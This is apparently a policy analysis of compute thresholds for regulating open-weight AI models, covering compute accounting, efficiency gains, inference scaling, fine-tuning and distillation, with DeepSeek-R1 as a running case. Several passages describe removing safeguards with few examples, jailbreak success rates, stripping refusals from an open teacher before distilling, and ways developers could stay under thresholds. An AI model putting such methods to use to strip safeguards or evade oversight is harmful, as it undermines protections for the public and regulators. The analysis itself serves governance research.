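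Setting a lower threshold for open releases than for hosted models would solve much of this problem. Heim and Koessler don't propose this, but two of their arguments support it. They say that a threshold can be cruder and cover more models if the requirements it triggers are mild, and a duty to test before release is fairly mild. They also suggest a safety buffer of about a factor of ten for future improvements in post-training, which had already produced gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute. This buffer matters more for open weights, because anyone can keep improving the model after release. It would lower a 10^25 threshold to 10^24, which would cover V3 and V4-Pro but not Llama 3 8B.

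Heim and Koessler considered a line in that range very cautious in 2024, and it would mean testing many harmless models. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU line to 10^26 because the present one covers too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. A regulator with a small staff has good reason to want the higher line for the obligations they had in mind, but applying it to open releases would exempt every model in the previous two paragraphs.

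Even a threshold of 10^24 would miss many specialised biological models, such as those that predict protein structures. Heim and Koessler report that biological models of this kind generally need about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models need. The rescinded American order set a separate threshold of 10^23 for biology, but Heim and Koessler were unsure whether it made sense, because data quality matters more for these models and their scaling laws are less well established.

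### What belongs in the count

The counts so far cover only pre-training. Developers also use compute for experiments, failed training runs, generating synthetic training data and further training after pre-training. No standard method exists for deciding how much of this compute to include in the total.

Heim and Koessler would count only the main pre-training run. They argue that scaling laws describe pre-training and that recounting after every round of fine-tuning would be impractical. In 2024 they also argued that fine-tuning was too small to matter, usually around 1 per cent of pre-training compute and at most about 14 per cent for a language model. Later estimates weaken that last argument. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning took about 1 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B, but that post-training took about 20 per cent of the total for DeepSeek-R1. If DeepSeek had spent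 the same share on V4-Pro, the model's total would be 12.1 × 10^24 FLOP, above the EU's threshold.

Erben and colleagues would count any computation that directly updates the final model's weights or produces training material specific to that model in its current state. Their example of the second kind is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and about 10^11 to train on it, so counting only the weight updates would miss more than 99 per cent of the computation. Language models now learn to reason in a broadly similar way, by generating many attempts at a problem and training on the results.

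The same test excludes compute spent on abandoned runs, which don't affect the final weights, and on synthetic data that another model could also use. Excluding synthetic data is hard to reconcile with the AI Act, whose explanatory text lists generating it among the activities that count towards training compute. To limit paperwork, developers wouldn't have to itemise operations that together made up less than 20 per cent of the total.

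Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want a much wider count. They argue that developers have an incentive to under-report and will shift work into any activity that is exempt. They would therefore include abandoned runs, the creation of datasets and the training of a teacher model for distillation. They criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for recommending that developers leave out discarded branches. Their main exemption is for work done purely to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, because counting such work would discourage it. Erben and colleagues reject this exemption because, they argue, safety training often improves ability too, and the two are hard to separate.

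The table applies the three proposals to a hypothetical model. In units of 10^24 FLOP, its developer used 8 for pre-training, 1.5 for post-training to improve the model's abilities, 2 for an abandoned run and 1 for reusable synthetic data.

| Activity | Heim and Koessler | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run (8) | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Post-training for ability (1.5) | No | Counts | Counts |
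| Abandoned run (2) | No | No | Counts |
| Reusable synthetic data (1) | No | No | Counts |
| Total | 8 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^24 | 12.5 × 10^24 |
| Over 10^25? | No | No | Yes |

A wide count of training compute, which includes abandoned attempts, is harder to game but also harder to check, because an outsider can't tell from a finished model how many attempts there were. Casper and colleagues would require itemised reports that regulators could audit, and a separate threshold for development cost as a backstop.

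Open releases complicate the counting of training compute. Casper and colleagues would leave out models and data that a developer downloads for free, partly because their history is often impossible to trace and partly because everyone else can get them too. A developer could exploit this exemption by publishing a half-finished model and then building on it. To prevent this, Casper and colleagues suggest counting anything the same developer released within, for example, six months before the new project began. Erben and colleagues consider mixture-of-experts models built from several existing models. They would count only the compute of the largest component, because the combined model may draw on abilities its components already had without gaining new ones, but they concede that this could let a developer hide compute. When a developer instead merges the weights of models trained on different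 data, they would count any shared base model once and add the compute spent on specialising each model.

No counting rule helps detect changes that use almost no compute. The Allen Institute for AI trained a version of Llama 3.1 405B, called Tülu, on pairs of better and worse answers. Erben and colleagues estimate that this stage took about 5 × 10^20 operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original training, and it raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. FAR.AI's removal of safeguards with 51 examples would not show up in a compute count either.

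### How many models cross the line

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year, because developers keep training bigger ones and the cost of each operation keeps falling. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026 (range 51 to 119) and 165 by the end of 2028. Above 10^26 FLOP, it forecasts 24 models by the end of 2026 (range 12 to 38) and 81 by the end of 2028.

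Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a similar figure for the higher threshold, about 30 models by the start of 2027. The forecast is based on trends in spending on the largest training run, chip prices, the length of training and the number of models released each year. The figure falls to about 10 if investment stalls and rises to about 80 if it booms. By the start of 2030, the central forecast is 235, with 61 and 528 in the alternative scenarios. Epoch counts only notable models and treats all versions built on one training run as a single model, so V3 and R1 count once. A law that counted every version separately would cover many more.

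Epoch's list of named models above 10^25 runs only to mid-2025, but it offers an early check on these forecasts. It contains 33 models, and Epoch could not rule out another 22. If all 22 also exceeded 10^25, the total of 55 would already be above the low end of the range forecast for the end of 2026, which suggests that the low end was too low. Only two listed models have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, whose estimate Epoch labels speculative.

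A count for 2026 would involve even more guesswork unless developers disclosed more than before. Epoch rated nine of its 33 entries as high-precision and gave no figure for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. Regulators who can require developers to disclose training compute are better placed to make an accurate count.

Most of the 33 models are hosted, and their developers have never published the weights, so a testing rule for open releases with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover far fewer models than the forecasts imply. A lower threshold would add many. In 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, though a threshold of 10^24 would cover only some of those.

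To keep the number of covered models manageable, Erben and colleagues suggest tying the threshold to the frontier, for example at a tenth of the largest known training run. In Epoch's central forecast, only 11 models released in 2030 would exceed that threshold. The design has a serious flaw for open releases: the threshold would rise whenever a company trained a bigger model, even an unpublished one, and each rise would exempt more open models from testing although they had become no safer. In 2025, with Grok-3 as the largest run, the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, already above the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

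## How efficiency gains weaken compute thresholds

The threshold in the EU's AI Act is fixed at 10^25 FLOP, but developers find better training methods and better data every year, so an ability that once took that much compute later takes much less. A model can then have the ability that lawmakers were worried about and still fall below the threshold.

### Effective compute

Researchers measure these gains with a quantity called effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, defines it as

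effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

The efficiency gain is how many times more compute an older method would need to produce an equally capable model. If a developer's methods are four times as efficient as those of 2024, a training run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP has an effective compute of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024 terms. The definition works poorly for distilled models because much of their efficiency comes from a larger model that someone had to train first.

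The same idea gives the compute needed for a fixed ability. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

where C₀ is the compute needed at the start. The table applies this to an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP in the year a regulator sets the threshold there.

| Years since the threshold was set | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
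| 2 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^22 |
| Time for the requirement to fall tenfold | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |

If efficiency triples each year (g = 3), a developer can reach the original ability after two years with a ninth of the threshold compute. The formula assumes that g is the same every year and at every scale of training, and both assumptions are uncertain.

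### Estimates of g

The most widely used estimate is that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of about 3 each year. An Epoch AI analysis of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 found that it halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent range of 4.5 to 14.3 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026).

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used newer data and estimated that efficiency improves by a factor of about 6 a year. It combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models. It then measured how much the score rose with compute within three generations of Meta's Llama models, where each generation was trained with one recipe. The scores of the leading models rose about 0.3 points a year more than their compute could explain, and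 a developer using unchanged methods would have needed about six times the compute to gain that much. The estimate depends heavily on which Llama generation is used to convert points into compute. Llama 2 implies a factor of 4 a year and Llama 3.1 a factor of 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

Higher estimates come from a simpler method. The analyst picks a level of ability, finds each model that reached it with less compute than any before, and fits a trend line to them. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) did this at several levels for models from 2023 to 2025, and found a median improvement of 16× per year and a weighted average of 60×. This method measures how quickly other developers can catch up with an existing ability, which anyone setting a threshold for open release needs to know. But each line rests on a handful of models, and so few can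 give an implausible rate. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with roughly a fifth of the compute. Extended over a year, that would be a 244-million-fold improvement (5^12).

Epoch AI's best guess for g is 10, including post-training, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. Tadepalli pools four estimates and gets 2.5. So g = 2 is near the bottom of the plausible range, 3 fits the older evidence on pre-training, and 10 is a reasonable guess for all stages of training together. If a regulator lowers the threshold each year as though g were 3, but it is really 10, the threshold will be 11 times too high after two years.

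Some evidence also suggests that g depends on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's summary, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, its advantage exceeds 20,000-fold. Much of the measured progress may therefore have come from applying a few good methods at ever larger scale. Tadepalli reports that gains unrelated to scale came to only 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 9 per cent a year. If future progress brought only gains of that kind, a 10^25 FLOP threshold would hardly weaken, since matching a model trained at the threshold today would still take 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP in two years.

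That rate looks far too slow for recent models such as DeepSeek-V3, which beat Llama 3.1 405B, released months earlier, with less than a tenth of the compute. One pair of models can't establish an annual rate, but the experiments behind the lower figure stopped at 10^18 FLOP and left out post-training. They also didn't directly test the effect of better data, which Epoch AI suspects explains much of the progress.

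### Why prices fall faster

People sometimes cite a larger number from Roodman and Bye (2026), whose *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell about 13-fold a year. By their estimate, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. Costs fell fastest just after a model first reached a score, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slowed to 4.7-fold two years later.

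The cost of running a model can fall for reasons unrelated to training efficiency, such as cheaper chips or competition between providers. It can also fall because developers use more training compute, since a small model trained for longer can match a bigger one that costs more to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate that developers can cut running compute about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much compute for training. Such a model would be cheaper to run and further above a training compute threshold.

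To isolate efficiency gains, *The Price of Progress* (2025) used only open-weight models, which limited the effect of competition, and divided the fall in their prices by the improvement in hardware. The result was a factor of about 3 a year, close to the pre-training estimate. Other ways of measuring prices give much slower declines. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that quality-adjusted posted prices roughly halved each year, while the price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens. If a regulator set g = 13 in the formula, a 10^25 threshold would fall to 5.9 × 10^22 after two years, instead of 1.1 × 10^24 with g = 3.

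### Wider access and a higher frontier

More efficient training lets smaller developers match older models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that takes 10,000 H100 chips to train in 2022. If efficiency triples each year (g = 3), training it two years later would take only about 1,000. Ordinary users benefit too, since the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

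The leading developers use the same improvements to build more capable models. Even with fixed compute, capability rises by the 0.3 points a year that Ho and colleagues measured, which is about the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The leaders may also gain more than others from each new method. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that doubles efficiency at 10^15 FLOP and multiplies it by 1,000 at 10^25. A review described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate.

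These two effects pull a threshold in opposite directions. A threshold meant to catch a particular danger, such as useful help with biological weapons, has to fall as the compute needed for that ability falls. At g = 3, the EU's 10^25 threshold from June 2024 would have dropped to about 6.4 × 10^23 by December 2026. That is just low enough to cover Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained with the less efficient methods of early 2024. A falling threshold should therefore take into account when a model was trained, or it will restrict old models that have become no more dangerous. There is also a limit to how far lowering the threshold can help. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that compute rules would probably stop working altogether if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

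If the threshold is meant to let a small regulator watch the most advanced models, it can rise. The delay before smaller developers catch up with the frontier gives governments time to study new abilities. This plan is sensible while the leading models are hosted, but a leading developer removes the delay if it publishes its weights.

Indexing a threshold, or adjusting it by a formula, still requires the regulator to choose what to track. Frontier training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year. Starting from 10^25, a threshold that follows the frontier would reach 2.0 × 10^26 after two years. One that follows a fixed ability would fall to 1.1 × 10^24, about 180 times lower, if the compute needed for that ability drops threefold a year (g = 3). A law that only requires the regulator to keep up with technical progress doesn't specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. A falling threshold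 suits open releases better, because one tied to the frontier exempts more of them each time it rises.

### Reasoning training

The annual rates average over some large jumps, and the biggest recent one came from reasoning training. In this method, the developer has a trained model attempt problems with checkable answers and adjusts its weights to favour successful attempts, so the model learns to work through a problem at length before answering.

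In 2025 Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on GPQA Diamond and 50 per cent on a set of hard mathematics problems, while o1-high scored 77 and 95 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training took less than 10 per cent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have made almost no difference. OpenAI hasn't confirmed which model o1 was based on, and part of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer when answering.

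The capability scores from Ho and colleagues can be converted into training compute. GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o1-high scores 2.28. Using the average Llama conversion, this gap of 0.51 is equivalent to about 21 times more training compute. The three separate Llama conversions give values between 13 and 70 times. Including the reasoning training in the FLOP count would have raised it by less than a tenth.

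Later models show the same pattern. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the same scale, against 2.09 for GPT-4.5, so ranking the two by training compute would put the weaker model first. For the open-weight Mistral Large 4, counting only pre-training compute would have missed all the extra training that improved the model in October 2026.

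This gap may narrow. Epoch AI found that pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year, while compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. If that rate continued once reasoning training made up a large part of the total, models would soon cross any fixed threshold that counts it. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next generation, GPT-6, to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

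### Inference scaling when the user sets the budget

Inference compute can also substitute for training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than usual typically makes up for about 100 times less training compute. In mathematics and coding, it estimates that 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute. By the first estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could sometimes perform like one trained with 10^26 FLOP, an example *Beyond Training* also uses.

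These amounts of inference are smaller than they sound, because a single answer takes very little compute. At two operations per active parameter for each token, a 10,000-token answer from DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes roughly 10^15 FLOP. A thousand such answers take 10^18, which is about 40 minutes of work for one H100 at 40 per cent utilisation. In practice the model needs several chips to hold its weights, and generating text usually uses them less efficiently. The thousand answers still take only about a ten-millionth of the compute DeepSeek used to train the model.

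Once the weights are public, the user's hardware budget is the only limit, and someone with one valuable target can spend more on a single task than any ordinary customer would. Barnett suggests that dangerous amounts of inference might require large computing clusters, which governments could monitor. That may be true of running thousands of automated researchers, but judging by the arithmetic above, a single task doesn't seem to require such a cluster.

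Extra attempts help most when the user can tell which one succeeded. An attacker can run a piece of exploit code to see whether it works, but checking a laboratory protocol takes materials, skill and time. Inference scaling therefore probably weakens compute thresholds more for cyber risks than for biological ones. Tools weaken the thresholds further. Epoch AI notes that o3 did significantly better with tools than without, and users of an open-weight model can connect any tools they like.

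### Fine-tuning and model expansion

Fine-tuning uses the same operations as pre-training, so enough of it amounts to more training. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer who takes a model below the threshold and continues training it on general data. If the model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the extra training takes 6 × 10^24, each run is below 10^25, but the total is 1.4 × 10^25. The explanatory text of the AI Act counts fine-tuning before deployment, so the EU would probably add the two. The rescinded American order left unclear whether they should be added.

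Counting all fine-tuning would be impractical because people do so much of it. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama. Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15 per cent of the original training compute. They derive this figure from DeepMind's scaling-law work, in which a model's loss varied by about 1 per cent for reasons unrelated to compute. The smallest improvement they can confidently detect is therefore 2 per cent, which takes 14.4 per cent more compute under the scaling law.

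A serious weakness of the rule is its assumption that fine-tuning improves a model as slowly as more pre-training would. The reasoning training behind o1 took less than 10 per cent of the original compute and would have been exempt. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a technique that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1 per cent of the original compute. A 15 per cent rule is useful for detecting a second round of general training, but it can't detect training that adds a dangerous skill with little compute.

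Model expansion enlarges a trained model, for example by adding layers, so that the bigger network doesn't have to learn everything from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20 to 76 per cent of the compute. A model that would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train from scratch would then take between 4.8 × 10^24 and 1.6 × 10^25, which could be above or below the EU threshold. They note that neither the AI Act nor the American order dealt with cases in which both the original and the expanded model stay below the threshold. Open releases make expansion easier, since a developer can expand a model that someone else paid to train.

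### What can be repaired

The simplest fix is to revise the threshold regularly. The AI Act lets the Commission change it in response to better algorithms or hardware, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the Act gives no formula for doing so. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a threshold left unchanged for t years becomes g^t times too high. With revisions every two years, the threshold would be 9 times too high by the end of each period at g = 3, and 100 times too high at g = 10. Revising it every six months would reduce those factors to about 1.7 and 3.2.

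A regulator can do this without knowing g by choosing a reference ability and looking up the least compute that any recent developer needed to reach it. The figures come from the developers, though, and arrive late. If the first unexpectedly efficient model is open-weight, people will already have downloaded it by the time the regulator lowers the threshold.

An effective-compute threshold would adjust automatically for efficiency gains. A May 2024 draft of California's Senate Bill 1047 came close to setting one. It covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. The final bill used fixed numbers instead. The draft rule would have been hard to apply because the result depends on g, the factor by which efficiency improves each year. After two years of progress, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP would be equivalent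 to 3.9 × 10^25 in 2024 terms at g = 2, 8.7 × 10^25 at g = 3 and 9.7 × 10^26 at g = 10. Only the last is above the threshold. A regulator could settle the question by testing the model, as the draft envisaged, but it would then be applying a benchmark threshold written in FLOP. It would also lose the main advantage of compute, which is that developers can estimate it before training begins.

Counting later stages of training is more practical, at least until release, because a developer can log its own post-training runs. Simply adding up the compute still undervalues reasoning training. To correct for this, a regulator would need to know how to weight each kind of training, and Epoch AI says nobody understands well how the different kinds contribute to ability or interact. The available corrections are too imprecise to settle a borderline case. If a developer used 5 × 10^24 FLOP with model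 expansion, the savings estimated by Pistillo and Villalobos would make that equivalent to between 6.3 × 10^24 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

Pistillo and Villalobos also want regulators to take inference compute into account. Before an open release, however, a developer can report only how much it used in its own tests. The workable alternative is a safety margin. Heim and Koessler suggest a tenfold margin for improvements in post-training. A margin of that size would cover about two years of efficiency gains at g = 3 and one year at g = 10. It would cover less time if it also had to allow for what users add through fine-tuning and longer reasoning.

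## Distillation into small open models

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Most of the compute goes into training the teacher, but size and compute thresholds usually measure only the student. A small student can therefore fall well below a threshold and still do much of what its teacher can.

### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then picking one. In the form of distillation that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. The developer runs the same text through both models and compares their predictions at each position:

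L = Σ p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

Here p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The loss L is zero when the two models agree, and training adjusts the student's weights to reduce it. If the teacher gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the loss is about 0.085. The student learns how plausible the second and third words are, as well as which word is most likely.

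This method requires the teacher's full set of probabilities, and it is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens. In practice the developer needs the teacher's weights, because hosted services normally return text and, at most, probabilities for a few likely tokens.

The other form needs nothing but text. The developer sends prompts to the teacher, saves the answers, throws out the bad ones and fine-tunes the student to predict the rest:

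L = −Σ log q(yₜ)

where yₜ is the token the teacher wrote at position t and q(yₜ) is the probability the student gave it. A paid interface is enough for this, since text is exactly what the customer is buying. With enough samples the two methods pull the student in the same direction, because the teacher picks each token about as often as its probabilities imply. Throwing out wrong answers changes this slightly in the student's favour, as it then learns only from the teacher's successes.

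### The DeepSeek-R1 students

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also published six smaller models distilled from it. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a training set of 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each. About 600,000 were worked solutions to problems, mostly in mathematics and coding. DeepSeek sampled several answers to each problem and kept only the correct ones. The remaining 200,000 covered general tasks such as writing and factual questions. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters for two or three passes through this set. It did not give the smaller models reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward training that had taught R1 to reason.

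DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead of distilling R1 into it. The model generated 512 answers per step, or over 5 million in total, six times the number of examples in the distillation set. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on AIME 2024 (a competition for strong school mathematicians), GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench (programming problems).

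| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher (671 billion parameters) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Distilled Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen with reinforcement learning only, 32 billion | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, Qwen's own reasoning model | 50.0 | 54.5 | 41.9 |
| Distilled Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
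| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

At 32 billion parameters, the distilled model outscored the one trained with reinforcement learning by 26 points in mathematics, 17 in coding and 7 in science. None of the distilled models matched R1 on these tests, and DeepSeek concluded that advancing the frontier may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

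These are DeepSeek's own figures. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B* page records separate tests in which the 32-billion-parameter student scored 64 per cent on GPQA Diamond, close to DeepSeek's result, and 56 per cent on a mock version of AIME, where OpenAI's o1 scored 73. The mock AIME uses different problems from DeepSeek's test, so the lower score doesn't contradict DeepSeek's 72.6 per cent, but it suggests that DeepSeek's figure slightly overstates the model's ability.

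Small models have since improved. NVIDIA's *OpenReasoning-Nemotron*, from July 2025, describes student models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, trained on several million samples from an updated version of R1, and reports that they far surpass DeepSeek's original distilled models. The gain may come partly from the better teacher and partly from the larger training set. By 2026, the best scores by any model on Epoch AI's two tests had reached 96 and 100 per cent. If small open models still trail the frontier by about a year, as they did in 2025, the strongest of late 2026 are roughly level with the leading hosted models of late 2025.

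### The student's own compute

The distillation set contains 804,745 × 5,355 ≈ 4.3 billion tokens, or 12.9 billion over three passes. By the 6ND formula, the 32-billion student took

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (12.9 × 10^9) ≈ 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP

which is 4,000 times less than the EU's threshold of 10^25. A server with eight H100s could do it in about nine days at 40 per cent utilisation. The 1.5-billion student would take a single H100 three or four days.

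Most of the compute behind each student went into its base model. Alibaba trained Qwen 2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, so training the 32-billion-parameter version took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and distillation added less than 0.1 per cent. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would cover this student only because the base model already exceeded it. The same threshold would miss the 8-billion-parameter Llama student, whose base model took roughly 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, even though that student solved five times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o.

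Rules for modified models also miss this kind of distillation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, that threshold is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about 400 times what the distillation used. The 15 per cent rule that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed for fine-tuning would also exempt the distillation by a wide margin.

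The training text was also cheap. DeepSeek spent about 5,000 GPU-hours creating it and values that time at $10,000, out of $294,000 for all the training that turned the V3 base model into R1. A developer buying the same 4.3 billion tokens through a hosted interface at, say, $10 per million would pay $43,000, plus the cost of any answers it discarded.

Distillation weakens the protection that a model's size seems to offer in an open release. R1, with 671 billion parameters, needs a large server, but its 1.5-billion-parameter student fits in under a gigabyte of memory at 4 bits per parameter. Once a developer publishes a big model, people with modest budgets can distill it into models that run on a laptop. Anyone who bases a release decision on who can run the original will underestimate how far its abilities can spread.

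### The accusations against Chinese developers

Soon after R1 appeared, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling OpenAI's models, which its terms of service forbid. Press reports said Microsoft had noticed people it linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in late 2024. OpenAI did not publish the evidence. In February 2026 it repeated the accusation in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives, and alleged that DeepSeek employees had used third-party routers to hide the source of their requests.

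That same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It said it traced the accounts through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. It attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek.

DeepSeek says in the *DeepSeek-R1* paper that it pre-trained the V3 base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and did not deliberately include text from OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers written by those models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek also reports an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model released in August 2024, before OpenAI had released a reasoning model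 to copy. Reinforcement learning alone raised the model's AIME score to 22 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for Qwen's instruction-tuned version.

That experiment is decent evidence that a model can learn to reason without copying a reasoning model, but it can't establish how DeepSeek made R1. DeepSeek's statement about web pages concerns pre-training, and distillation usually comes later. The accusers' evidence is also incomplete, because account logs can show who requested text and how much they took, but not what they did with it. Sixteen million exchanges is 20 times the number of examples in DeepSeek's distillation set, which would have been ample to train a small model. The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek are fewer than a fifth as many as the examples in that set. They might have helped with particular skills, but they could hardly account for R1 as a whole.

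The dispute has made American companies more reluctant to publish weights. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, an October 2026 policy brief, reports that the leading laboratories keep even their older models closed, partly for fear of distillation. The same companies want Congress to exempt them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against distillation. The brief proposes that companies using the exemption be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. This would be a substantial concession, because a distiller with the weights can copy the model's full output probabilities and has no account to ban.

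### Skills and safeguards in the student

Small students pick up reasoning ability more readily than knowledge. The 1.5-billion-parameter student solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o, but on GPQA Diamond, a four-option test where guessing gives 25 per cent, it scored only 34 per cent against GPT-4o's 50. This fits Li's finding that facts are much harder to compress than skills. DeepSeek's choice of examples may also explain part of the difference, since the set included about 395,000 in mathematics and 211,000 in coding but only 10,000 in science and other technical subjects.

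None of these tests measured dangerous skills directly. The ability to find and exploit software flaws will probably transfer fairly well, because it depends heavily on coding and reasoning, and the 32-billion-parameter student kept most of R1's coding score. Help with biological weapons depends more on specialised knowledge, which a small student may lack unless its base model already had it or the user supplies documents. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper warns that better reasoning makes dangerous plans more workable. Its example is instructions for making explosives, which users could get from R1 by jailbreaking it (wording a request to get around a model's refusals).

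A hosted teacher model's safeguards limit what a distiller can collect. If the model refuses to discuss pathogens and its provider bans accounts that keep asking, the distiller gets few examples to train on. With an open-weight teacher, the distiller can first remove the refusals and then generate as many examples as needed. Distillation therefore seems more likely to spread a dangerous skill once the weights of a model with that skill are released.

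Whether the student refuses harmful requests depends on its own training. Five of DeepSeek's six students started from base models, which had not been trained as assistants, so they could learn to refuse only from the distillation set. DeepSeek generated the reasoning examples with an intermediate version of R1, before the final stage of training meant to make the model less harmful, so the students could not learn from the finished teacher's behaviour. Even if a teacher refuses reliably, a developer who keeps only useful answers will discard the refusals along with the mistakes.

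R1 did not have much safe behaviour to pass on to the models distilled from it. In DeepSeek's own safety tests, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25 per cent of questions, and to 86 per cent when testers added jailbreak instructions. On DeepSeek's hosted service, a separate filter cut those figures to 8.5 and 4.3 per cent. The filter is not part of the weights, so downloaded copies of R1 and its distilled models do not include it.

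Distillation can also make a student easier to confuse. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 safety, security and privacy tests on more than 120 models. On the same base architecture, adversarial robustness fell from 56.9 to 2.6 out of 100 with off-policy distillation, in which the student learns only from text the teacher wrote and never gets feedback on its own. On-policy distillation adds that feedback by having the student write answers and using the teacher's probabilities to correct them token by token. Without it, Deniz and colleagues argue, the student's probabilities concentrate on a few continuations, and small changes in a prompt disrupt its answers.

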